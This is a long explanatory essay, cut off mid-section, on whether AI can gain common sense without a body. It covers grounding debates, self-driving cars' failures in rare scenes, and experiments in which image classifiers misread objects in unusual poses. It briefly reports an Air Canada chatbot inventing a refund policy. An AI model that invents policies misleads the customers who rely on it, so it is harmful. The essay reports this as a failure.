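# Common sense without a body: what AI can learn from text, and why self-driving cars misread unusual scenes

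## Common sense, embodiment and how a self-driving car reads a scene

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, common sense means broad everyday knowledge of objects, people and events, and the ability to use it in new situations. Philosophers and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a machine can acquire it, and from what. Some hold that it comes only from living in the world with a body. Others think that written language, alone or with pictures, may contain enough of it. Self-driving cars come up often in this dispute because some of their mistakes in unusual scenes look like lapses that few human drivers would make.

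A language model trained only on text has no sensors and doesn't move anything. A self-driving car has cameras and other sensors, travels through real streets, and runs software that learned largely from recordings of driving. Because of these differences, we can't directly infer what text can teach from a car's failures, or what a car can perceive from a language model's successes.

### Two definitions of common sense

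In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to make effective use of "ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" to reach ordinary practical goals. AI researchers had spent decades writing down facts that everybody knows and nobody mentions, such as that the dead stay dead, or that you cannot pick up a thing unless you are near it. Cyc, the longest-running project of this kind, holds millions of such items and, as of 2019, had more than 1,100 procedures for drawing conclusions from them. Brachman and Levesque argue that no number of these facts adds up to common sense. Someone who can answer at once whether a wheelbarrow outweighs a grizzly bear has shown some knowledge, but being told to "use a little common sense" requires a person to apply knowledge in deciding what to do next.

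They also say that much of a day is routine, including an uneventful drive to work, and that the ability comes into play when something odd interrupts the routine. People first use past experience to explain the event quickly or choose what to do next, and they turn to slower analysis only if that fails.

In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) treats inference as central to common sense, which she defines as "the ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations and events". This ability draws on rich background knowledge of how the physical and social world works. Its conclusions are provisional. For example, people who see a certain drawing of two monsters in a tunnel assume that a hostile monster is chasing a frightened one, although the two faces are identical. When they learn that the monsters are practising a dance, they revise the story. Drivers also need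 to make and revise such inferences, and they have to form a plausible story about a scene and then act on it within a second or two.

Choi pairs physical and social knowledge, but it helps to keep them separate here because a system could be good at one and poor at the other. Physical knowledge, often called naive physics, includes knowing that objects persist when hidden, that liquids run to the lowest point, and that loads fall when their support goes. Social knowledge, or folk psychology, covers what people want and intend, and what their rules are for. Understanding a stop sign takes both. The physical part is knowing that a steel plate on a post will still be there in a second. The social part is knowing that the sign applies to drivers on this road, that it exists to keep crossing traffic from colliding, and that the same sign in a sign shop's window doesn't apply to anyone.

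### Embodiment and grounding

Embodiment means having a body that senses the physical world, acts in it and is affected by the consequences. Grounding is the link between a symbol, such as the word "truck", and the thing in the world it stands for. A dictionary alone does not provide this link, because it defines "truck" only with other words.

Perception and action develop together in a growing child, but a machine can have one without the other. A traffic camera with software that labels passing vehicles perceives without acting. The label "truck" appears when a truck goes by, so it has at least a weak link to trucks, but the camera doesn't affect the traffic, and nothing happens to the camera when the label is wrong. A text-only model, which has learned from written text and from no images, sound or robot data, neither perceives nor acts. If its words have any grounding, they have it indirectly,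 through the people who wrote the text. A robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, both perceives and acts. It detects a truck and brakes for it, and if it brakes too late, it is in the collision.

A child who touches a hot stove learns on the spot, but a robotaxi learns from the consequences of its driving more slowly. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes the process. An evaluation program flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. It then tests the new software in simulation before sending it to the cars. The software also learns by trial and error in the simulator, from rewards and penalties. The car has a body in the full sense of the definition, but much of the learning from what happens to that body takes place later and somewhere else.

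### Learning from text, and from text with pictures

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and its basic training task is to predict the next word. Suppose a passage in the training text begins "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it". The network assigns a probability to every word that might follow. If the passage in fact went on with "shattered", the training procedure nudges the parameters so that "shattered" would have received a little more probability. For a text of words w₁ to w_T, training lowers the sum

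−Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

which is small when the network gave high probability to the words that actually came. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The procedure repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Nobody enters a rule that glass breaks. Whatever the parameters come to encode about glass, they encode because it improved the predictions.

The same network produces text by picking a word according to its probabilities, adding it to the passage and starting again. Choi describes GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, composing coherent paragraphs this way without listing alternative sentences, and she compares it to a person thinking out loud. Companies usually train a model further on example answers and people's ratings before releasing it as an assistant.

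A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Usually, a second network converts a picture into lists of numbers in the format that the language model uses for words, so that a picture and a question about it form one sequence. The model then trains on pictures paired with text, such as captions or questions and answers, and its task is still largely to predict the next word from the picture and the words so far. It learns to associate the word "octagon" with patterns of pixels as well as with other words. This gives it roughly the same grounding as the camera on the pole. The model still has no body, and it does not choose where the camera points.

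Some driving software already uses vision-language models. Waymo fine-tuned one from Gemini, Google's family of general models, on its own driving data to use Gemini's broad knowledge in rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire up ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, but the model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

### One stop sign, from sensor to brake

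An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a traditional design that divides the work into perception, which finds what is there, prediction, which forecasts how it will move, and planning, which chooses what the car does. For example, a car with this design might approach a junction where it faces a stop sign while another car comes from the side.

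The design that Waymo (2024) announced for its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radar units and a set of external microphones, with a range of up to 500 metres. According to Waymo (2026), the cameras detect road signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar sends out laser beams and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures distance, speed and size, and keeps working in bad weather. The microphones detect sirens.

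**Perception.** The software turns these signals into objects with positions. If the cameras detect a stop sign, lidar can help the system work out that it is only a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus (Waymo, 2021). Waymo also maps stop signs, kerbs and lane markings before it begins service in an area, and the car matches this map with live sensor data as it drives. An ordinary stop sign therefore looks like one in the camera image, registers as a solid plate on lidar, and appears on the map.

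The system next predicts what the other car will do. According to Waymo (2020), the map shows that the other driver also has a stop sign, and the software can respond early if that car is going too fast to stop. A person would attribute this to knowing what stop signs are for, but the software needs only a map entry and a learned pattern of how cars behave near them. At an ordinary junction, both lead to the same prediction.

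**Planning.** Finally, the system chooses a path and a speed, for example to slow down, stop at the line, give way or move off. In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer checks the trajectory that the learned model produces.

End-to-end systems merge these steps into one network that takes in raw sensor data, outputs driving actions and is trained as a whole. Xu and colleagues say that this approach scales well and that people no longer have to label every intermediate concept by hand. The older, modular design is easier to interpret and debug. If a modular car runs a stop sign, an engineer can check whether the sign was missing from the list of perceived objects or the planner failed to respond to it, whereas a pure end-to-end network may contain no such list.

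The two designs have become more alike. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end architecture, and that Waymo has published a research model, EMMA, that maps camera data directly to driving outputs. Waymo describes its current software as a hybrid that trains end to end but keeps explicit objects and road features for safety checks.

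Self-driving systems also vary in how much of the driving they do. The Society of Automotive Engineers defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At the lower levels the software is driver assistance and a human must supervise it all the time, so an accident involves a lapse by the human as well as by the software. According to *Leveraging LiDAR-Based Simulations to Quantify the Complexity of the Static Environment*, a Level 3 system calls on the driver only in emergencies, and Level 4 and 5 systems need no human supervision. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, works only within its operational design domain, the set of places and conditions its makers designed it for, and parks itself if those conditions are no longer met. When a robotaxi's software has low confidence about a scene, it can contact a remote assistant. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip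 Koopman argues that robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without these assistants.

### Unfamiliar scenes, and why they stay rare

Machine learning works best on inputs that resemble its training data. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use "out-of-distribution" for conditions that differ from those represented in training, and warn that such inputs can undermine the learned parts of a robot. One reason, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025), is that learned models often rely on coincidental correlations in their training data that may not hold elsewhere.

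Koopman gives the example of a car trained on dry roads and wet ones. A damp road falls between the two groups of examples, so the software might arbitrarily treat it as either. A frozen road is far outside both groups, so the software has no basis for a response. Whether something is out-of-distribution depends on the training data, however common it is in the world. High-visibility vests, for example, are out-of-distribution for a car whose training avoided construction zones.

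The objects in a scene can all be familiar even when their combination is new. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, a car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A scene is a semantic anomaly when a new combination changes what its parts mean, as when a stop sign appears in a picture on a billboard.

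Collecting more driving data is an obvious remedy, but an increasingly expensive way to find rare scenes because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out, each additional hour of fleet driving yields mostly common ones. Xu and colleagues at Waymo used hand-written rules and AI models to search 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult and unusual situations, and found 6,888 miles that qualified, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept 30 per cent of those, leaving some 2,000 miles, or about 0.03 per cent of the total. The figure depends on what the researchers counted as unusual, but a different list would have to be much longer before such scenes stopped being rare.

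A large fleet meets rare events often. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so something that happens once in a million miles turns up every week. The important factor is the number of different kinds of rare event. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a test car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and the developers test for a billion miles.

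| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between meetings with any one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind met | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

The test car meets about a thousand surprises in each of Koopman's two worlds. In the first, the same hundred kinds keep recurring, and engineers can fix them. In the second, nearly every surprise is new, 99 per cent of the kinds have not yet appeared when testing ends, and the repairs have made almost no difference. Koopman invented these numbers, and he put a question mark after his suggestion that real roads resemble the second world. In his later essay, he writes as if the question were settled, saying that the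 number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes.

Rarity also makes training harder. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) traces the problem to how a network learns. Each training step uses a batch of examples to estimate the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. Uneventful miles add noise to this estimate and almost no information about how to handle danger. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if a fraction ρ of the examples is safety-critical, the variance of the estimate from all the data is at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate from the critical examples alone. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger. The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from. The paper's preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous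 vehicles* (2022), puts the average distance per fatal event at about 100 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver.

One option is to train on selected critical examples, although it is difficult to decide in advance which examples are critical. Liu and Feng also note that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of practice. A machine that could reason from general knowledge might likewise be able to drive without having encountered every rare scene on the road. They name language models and vision-language models as a promising source of that reasoning, but caution that such models sometimes make things up.

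## The argument that common sense needs a body

The case for embodiment joins two lines of thought, one about skill and one about meaning. People know how to do a great many things that they can't put into words, and they learned to do them by practice. Words have to connect with the world somewhere, and a system that has met only words seems to lack the connection. Four sets of writers developed these ideas separately between the 1960s and 2020. Combined, they give the following argument:

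1. Much of common sense is know-how that nobody can write down as a list of facts.
2. An agent gains this know-how by perceiving the world and acting in it.
3. Symbols that lead only to other symbols have no meaning of their own.
4. A system that learns only from text learns only how symbols relate to one another.
5. Common sense requires symbols, or other internal states, that have meaning of their own.
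6. Only a body can provide the experience that know-how comes from, and the contact with the world that meaning comes from.

Conclusion: common sense requires a body.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for premise 1, the roboticist Rodney Brooks for premise 2, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad for premise 3, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller for premise 4. Premise 5 usually goes unstated, and people who accept the rest disagree about premise 6. The premises make up two arguments for the same conclusion, one only about skill (premises 1, 2 and 6) and one only about meaning (premises 3 to 6), so a reply that answers only one does not refute the other.

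### Know-how, perception and action

Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the early 1960s, when the field's leading programs applied explicit rules to symbols. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and *Mind over Machine* (1986), the latter written with his brother, he argued that such programs imitate only a small part of intelligence, "knowing-that", which is the conscious, step-by-step reasoning people use on an unfamiliar problem. People use "knowing-how" to recognise a face or drive to work, when they respond to a situation without considering alternatives.

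Dreyfus thought that know-how depends on a background of goals, culture and bodily experience, which determines what a person notices and ignores. A driver may know the rule about stopping for obstacles, but they need this background to see that a drifting plastic bag isn't one. More rules would not help, because people would need the same background to apply them.

Many AI researchers ridiculed this criticism at first, but by the 1990s the field had accepted much of it. It is a strong objection to hand-built collections of facts such as Cyc. It applies less clearly to language models, because nobody writes rules for them.

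Premise 1 could mean that nobody can state common sense as rules for a machine to follow, and Dreyfus gave good reasons to believe that. It could also mean that common sense leaves no usable trace in anything people write. The argument needs this second, much stronger claim to rule out learning from text. But a novelist's description of someone edging across an icy yard carries some information about how people walk on ice, even though it states no theory of friction.

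According to Ma and Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), Brooks held in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that intelligence needs only perception and action. An internal model of the world is then just an optimisation that makes the task tractable. On this view, an agent becomes competent by coping with a real, changing environment, and a system that never senses or acts has no real competence.

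This partly supports premise 2. Brooks's claim is about what intelligence consists of, and an agent that perceives and acts could have acquired its abilities in some other way. A foal, for example, can walk the day it is born, with little practice, although evolution shaped that ability over many generations of animals with legs.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, Harnad set out the "symbol grounding problem", which is how a system's symbols could mean something without anyone to interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his central example, in which a learner who knows no language at all has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of shapes the learner looks up leads only to more shapes, which Harnad called a merry-go-round. Someone who reads Chinese can interpret the entries, but that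 meaning comes from the reader.

Harnad's answer was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. An object projects a shape onto a sensory surface such as the retina, and the system keeps a copy of that shape, which Harnad called an iconic representation. The system then extracts, from many such copies, the features that distinguish one category from another. These features form a categorical representation, which can be given a name.

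Only a basic set of words needs this treatment. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) recounts that Harnad thought the rest of a language could come from combining the basic symbols. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. Premise 3 therefore requires sensory contact only for the basic words, and a person could still learn most of what they know from language.

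Harnad has kept to this position since chatbots arrived. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, he distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. He also distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person. The first tests only conversation, while the second also tests what a robot can do in the world and requires its words to be grounded in those abilities.

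Some roboticists reject the problem itself. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, calls it ill-posed because it inherits early AI's assumption that a mind is a system for manipulating symbols by rules. If a mind doesn't start with meaningless symbols, nobody has to explain how they acquire meaning. That would remove premise 3 as Harnad framed it. But this argument is little help with a text-only model, which does start with symbols and has nothing else.

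Bender and Koller described a newer version of the problem in a 2020 paper, using a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything the messages describe, but it learns the statistics of which signals follow which extremely well. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but the octopus doesn't know that one signal stands for a coconut, or that the signals stand for anything.

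The story contains a claim about meaning and a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would be exposed when a castaway asked about something that required knowledge of real objects, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and in their version of the story the castaways might never notice the switch. The prediction has therefore held up poorly, but premise 4 depends on the claim about meaning, which doesn't need the prediction. A critic can hold that the octopus's messages mean nothing to it even if every reply is perfect, but then the critic can't use the octopus's behaviour as evidence.

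### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that common sense needs a body may be making any of three claims, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| A physical body is necessary | An agent that gained common sense inside a simulation |
| Perception and interaction are necessary, but may be virtual | A model that gained common sense from text or recordings, without acting |
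| A body is the most efficient teacher, but not the only possible one | A bodiless system that learned as much from as little experience |

Brooks's view fits the first claim, because he insisted on building systems that act in the real world. Dreyfus's view is close to it, although he thought background understanding depends on culture as well as the body. Harnad's robotic version of the Turing test also requires physical abilities.

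Bisk and colleagues make the second claim in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020). According to Ma and Narayanan, Bisk's group argues that an agent must combine several senses and interact with its surroundings to understand language, but that those surroundings can be virtual. Ma and Narayanan also place Yann LeCun in this camp. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed in 2022 that agents could build their own models of the world by interacting with physics simulations. He is better known for remarking that AI systems lack the common sense of a cat. That remark is compatible with all three claims, since a cat has a body, a lifetime of interaction and a very efficient way of learning.

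In *Common Sense Is All You Need*, Latapie (2025) interprets the second claim very broadly. Latapie counts an agent as embodied if it perceives and acts in any structured environment, including a set of abstract puzzles, and calls this "cognitive embodiment". An agent that manipulates coloured grids to work out a hidden rule would qualify. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in physical space, so they call an agent that works entirely on the internet non-embodied. In both papers, a machine needs to act, observe the result and act again, so they disagree more about the word "embodied" than about what a machine needs.

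Latapie also applies the idea to self-driving cars, and predicts that without common sense they will never reach Level 5, at which a car drives anywhere with no human help. In his view, a Level 4 car's reliance on remote assistance shows that it lacks common sense. He compares further progress along current lines to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes optimal decisions but needs infinite computing power. The analogy doesn't establish where progress will stop. A robotaxi also already has the physical body that the first claim requires, so if it lacks common sense, a body isn't enough and something else must be missing, such as a different way of learning.

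### Intelligence without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that a system's symbols need grounding, and deny that this takes a body. They begin by defining intelligence as four properties, chosen so that an agent with all of them would satisfy five published definitions:

- **Motivation**, which sets goals and ranks some states of the world above others.
- **Prediction** of the signals the agent receives.
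- **Understanding of causality**, so that the agent can tell which changes its own actions produce.
- **Learning from experience**, which means using past results to reach better states.

They then ask what each property requires. They argue that prediction requires no grounding, because language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone. The other three do require it. A purely predictive system has no basis for preferring one outcome to another, so its goals must come from something outside the symbols, such as people's ratings of its answers. To learn about causes, an agent has to act and observe what follows in an environment with consistent rules. To learn from experience, it needs a way to value outcomes and a way to find better ones. Ma and Narayanan point to programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error as evidence that a digital environment can supply all this.

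Their thought experiment involves a language model that lives on a server, browses the internet, writes its own tools and must earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes, compare the income from each line of work, and expand the profitable ones. A cooperative human transfers money and gets the model onto websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

Ma and Narayanan thus reject premise 6 but accept most of the others. They agree that symbols need a connection to something outside them, and their account of causality is close to Brooks's view that competence comes from perceiving and acting. They take no side on whether text alone can ground meaning. Their reply offers little support for a text-only model, however, because they think a program with no interaction could imitate patterns but not generalise beyond its training.

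It also concerns intelligence rather than common sense. Ma and Narayanan consider the objection that physical intuition requires a body, and answer that this "may be true" but that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. An agent that works only online can achieve its goals without it. Common sense, however, includes knowing that loads fall and liquids spill. Their imaginary agent could earn money for years, and count as intelligent by their definition, without knowing what happens when someone tips over a glass of water.

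They argue that a system could in principle learn such things without a body, and cite neural networks that learned about gravity from images. But they concede that this is "extremely inefficient". They conclude that bodily experience is the most efficient way to acquire the physical half of common sense, and may be the only tractable one.

### Whether text can refer to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute premise 4. They note that writers use "grounding" in five senses. It can mean a word's links to other words, the way two speakers settle what they are talking about, or a connection to a store of facts. The other two senses matter most here. They are sensorimotor grounding, a link between a word and representations of sight, sound or movement in the same mind, and referential grounding, a link between a representation and the thing in the world that it represents.

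They argue that Harnad offered the first when his problem called for the second. Connecting the word "football" to a mental image of a ball and the feeling of kicking one joins one representation to others, but it doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a football. If the explanation is that the image resembles a ball, the theory still has to explain why that resemblance makes it an image of one. Adding sensors to a machine therefore moves the problem from words to sensory representations without solving it.

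Their own solution, published in its final form as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referring to something:

1. An internal state has to carry information about the thing, through a chain of causes that may be long and indirect.
2. The state has to have a history of selection, in evolution, learning or training, that favoured it because it carried that information.

The second condition comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. The heart has that function because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce.

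Text can meet the first condition because people write about a world that affects them. If stop signs worked differently, people would write different things about them, and a model trained on that writing would have different parameters. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how people learn about quarks and ancient cities, through books, instruments and other people's reports. They acknowledge that a language model differs substantially from a living creature because it depends on such reports for everything.

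Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning, the further training that companies give a model before release, can meet the second condition. If trainers favour accurate answers, they also favour internal states that carry information about how things are, and those states persist because of that information. This process requires no camera or body. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text could sometimes be enough. Researchers have trained networks to predict legal moves in board games and found that the networks encode the state of the board, and that this encoding affects the moves they predict. However, a board game is a formal system with strict rules, so the finding may not extend to things like wet roads.

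The two conditions imply that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Connecting an already trained language model to a robot, so that it turns requests into motor commands, does not by itself give the model's words new meaning. A body can make a difference when it shapes the training. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, the robot's own joint positions and the actions it took, so training favours internal states that help actions succeed.

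Several critics dispute this account. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the only kind of grounding that matters here, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Harnad argues that a reader can ground new words through descriptions of other people's experience only if the reader has already grounded some words directly, and a text-only model has grounded none. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller. People also tune a controller's internal states because those states guide successful behaviour, and if those states refer to temperature or pressure, then reference requires little.

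Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept a low bar for grounding. They say explicitly that grounded internal states don't imply a mind, and that they aren't claiming language models understand or know anything. If they are right, premise 4 is false as stated and the argument from meaning loses its main support. The argument from skill is unaffected, because a model's word "ice" could refer to ice even if the model were very bad at judging how fast a car can take a frozen bend.

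### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue instead, in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. In their view, the models have no grounding of their own and rely on that of the people who wrote the training text. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow and felt how cold it is, and can be asked to defend the statement. The writing of millions of such people contains regularities that mirror the world. A model that learns those regularities can give correct answers about snow because the writers had already connected the words to it.

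They put this in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the relations between them. Let h be a person's situation when asking a question, including what they already know and want to find out. The person can consult reliable writing and draw a set of conclusions, P_human(h). Alternatively, the person can ask a language model and interpret its output, which gives another set, P_AI(h). The model succeeds if

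P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that it supports no conclusion that the person couldn't have drawn from the reliable sources. When an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, its output included something the airline's documents did not support, and the condition failed. The person also has a third way to reach a conclusion, a relation from h directly to the world W that stands for looking, touching and trying things out. Nothing on the model's side corresponds to it.

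The condition measures agreement with human sources rather than truth. The paper counts it as a failure when a customer-service chatbot at Klarna, a payments company, correctly answered a question about Python code, because Klarna's own material didn't cover programming. The formula is therefore an awkward standard for common sense, where the interesting cases are those that no document covers. A driver who meets a strange object in the road, for example, uses the third way and looks at it.

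Floridi and colleagues reject the idea that text-only models refer to the world independently. They argue that even if some of a model's internal states track things in the world, the tracking is parasitic on connections that human writers made. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the connections come from human writers, so the disagreement is over whether borrowed connections count. Everyone learns many such connections from other people. People blind from birth, for example, use colour words competently, although they can draw on their other senses when they learn the language around those words. A text-only model borrows all of its connections, and the two papers differ on whether that makes its knowledge different in kind from a person's or an extreme case of the same kind.

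Borrowed grounding supports premises 3 and 4 of the original argument but casts doubt on premise 5, the unstated one. Brachman and Levesque define common sense in terms of using everyday knowledge effectively, and don't mention who first connected the words to the world. If a model can use borrowed knowledge to make sensible decisions in new situations, it has common sense by their definition, whether or not its symbols have meaning of their own. Floridi and colleagues expect the borrowing to work where people have written plenty of accurate and consistent text, and to fail gradually elsewhere. Researchers can test this prediction without agreeing on a theory of meaning.

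The paper gives less support to premise 6. Floridi and colleagues say that cameras and robotic limbs would not close the gap, because a robot still processes digital representations of what its sensors detect and doesn't experience the world as a person does. By this standard, a robotaxi is no better grounded than a chatbot. They leave open whether a much richer connection between sensing and movement could count as grounding. But if ordinary robots don't meet this standard, having a body can't be what makes the difference. A brain also works on signals from its sense organs, so the requirement becomes experience, which is far harder to check for.

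### The snowman in the road

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the argument to driving in a 2019 essay for the magazine Aeon. The Next Web republished it in 2021 as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can*, though the essay itself never mentions Tesla. Mitchell asks what a driver should do after rounding a bend and finding something in the road. Most people would drive over a torn paper bag but swerve around broken glass. They would stop for a dog but keep going towards a flock of pigeons, expecting the birds to fly off. They might drive through a heap of snow but steer around a snowman somebody had carefully built, without expecting it to cross the road.

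Self-driving cars did badly at this, according to Mitchell. They braked suddenly for things no human would stop for, and the most common accident involving them was a human driver rear-ending them. She doubted that more training data or explicit rules would fix this, because the cars lacked the "core knowledge" about objects, animals and people that humans are born with or learn by living in the world. This knowledge lets a driver who sees a ball bounce into the street expect a child to run after it.

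She says much of this knowledge is unwritten and not even conscious. This is premise 1 in its broader sense, which learning from text would have to overcome. For premise 2, she points to babies, who appear to start reasoning about why other people reach for objects at about the time they can reach for objects themselves. The timing fits the idea that babies gain understanding by acting, although both abilities could also depend on a brain that is maturing anyway. Another of her examples suggests that some understanding doesn't depend on acting. Babies show that they expect a hidden object to go on existing at around two to five months, when they can hardly handle anything. They must either be born with that expectation or learn it largely by watching, which a machine can also do.

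Mitchell comes close to claiming that a physical body is necessary. The US defence research agency DARPA had started a programme to build agents that learn from videos or virtual reality and pass tests designed for babies. She thought an agent might pass the tests without having the general abilities behind them. She suspected that encyclopedias, videos and virtual environments would not be enough, and that an agent would need the right innate knowledge, the right way of learning and a chance to grow up in the world among people. Her view of innate knowledge differs from that of Latapie, who wants systems to start with as little prior knowledge as possible.

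Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, replied in a single paragraph, *How do you teach a car that a snowman won’t walk*. He calls it a myth that core knowledge exists, that people share it, and that a self-driving car needs it. He says the driver who trusts common sense and ploughs through a pile of leaves or a flock of pigeons is the one who hits a hidden tree trunk and claims that nobody could have predicted it. He says a car will learn a different common sense, built around road safety, and won't be misled in that way.

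Downes gives no evidence against core knowledge, and the infant experiments are good reason to think it exists. His better point is that human common sense may be a poor model for a machine driver. People take risks based on what usually happens, and a machine with lidar might do better to treat every heap as solid. But it would then brake for every heap, and Mitchell says that cars that do this get hit from behind. To avoid both hitting dangerous heaps and braking for harmless ones, the car has to tell them apart, by whatever method.

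On Downes's view, a car would acquire this ability by driving, which is close to Brooks's idea that competence comes from coping with an environment. But as Koopman illustrated with his two imaginary worlds, if most surprises are new, experience on the road won't cover them, and the car will need knowledge from somewhere else. Downes can point out that Waymo's robotaxis are already in service and nobody had to raise a machine like a child, although the cars can still get help from remote assistants.

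## Recognising familiar objects in unusual positions

Most people can recognise a bus lying on its side, even if every bus they have seen was upright. Someone who thinks common sense needs a body can explain this easily. People have picked things up, turned them over and walked round them since infancy, so they have learned how an object's appearance changes as it turns. A network trained on photographs has done none of these things. If this explanation is right, networks should do badly with familiar objects in unusual poses, and more photographs should not fix the problem. Tests since 2018 have confirmed the first prediction for most of the networks and models they covered, but have given less support to the second.

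### A school bus from every angle

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Google's image classifier Inception-v3. For each picture, it assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels, such as "school bus" and "fire engine". It learned these labels from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and the label it rates most probable is correct for about 77 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures.

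Photographs of overturned buses are scarce, so the researchers bought computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, and used graphics software to draw them in any position. They first checked that the drawings were realistic enough for Inception-v3 to recognise, and it named the objects correctly 83 per cent of the time when they stood upright at ordinary distances.

Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three are angles: yaw (turning on the spot), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways). The other three give its position, including its distance from the camera. Let w stand for these six numbers and φ for everything that stays fixed, such as the object's shape, its paint and the lighting. The software draws the picture R(w; φ), and the classifier gives some wrong label t a probability f_t. The researchers looked for the pose

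w* = arg max f_t(R(w; φ)),

which is the one that makes the classifier most confident in the wrong label. Their best method nudged each number slightly up and down, measured how the probability changed, and moved the pose in the direction that raised it. For a typical object and wrong label, this produced the chosen mistake in 92 per cent of attempts.

The researchers also drew each object in three million random poses, without searching for bad ones. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09 per cent of these poses, which is the study's best-known figure. Results ranged from 0.29 per cent for a jeep to about 50 per cent for an umbrella. The school bus scored 3.48 per cent; the classifier recognised it from the front but failed when it was upside down or too close to the camera. For poses that the classifier had got right, the smallest change in pitch that caused a mistake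 was typically about 8 degrees.

The 3.09 per cent figure reflects random changes in the object's position and distance as well as its rotation, and the classifier's correct answers came mostly from objects near the camera. Nobody could name a jeep from a small patch of its underside, and Alcorn and colleagues acknowledge that not every view can be matched to a category. They had no human scores for comparison.

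The failures also occurred in other systems and with real objects. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified and tested them on YOLOv3, a detector that draws boxes around objects and labels them, which is closer to what a car's perception software does. YOLOv3 had detected the school bus in all 36 ordinary views, but detected it in only 4 of these 1,350 poses. The researchers also filmed a real street sign, umbrella, phone and pair of jeans from strange angles, and Inception-v3 made confident mistakes on those too.

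### Why retraining on bad poses did not carry over

An obvious fix is to train a network on the poses it gets wrong. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet, a 2012 network. They took 30 objects and added a new category for each to the training data, with 1,300 pictures of the object in poses that had fooled a classifier. On new random poses of the same 30 objects, AlexNet's median error fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. They then tested it on seven objects it had never seen, each from the same class as one of the 30, such as a different model of the same type of vehicle. The error fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent.

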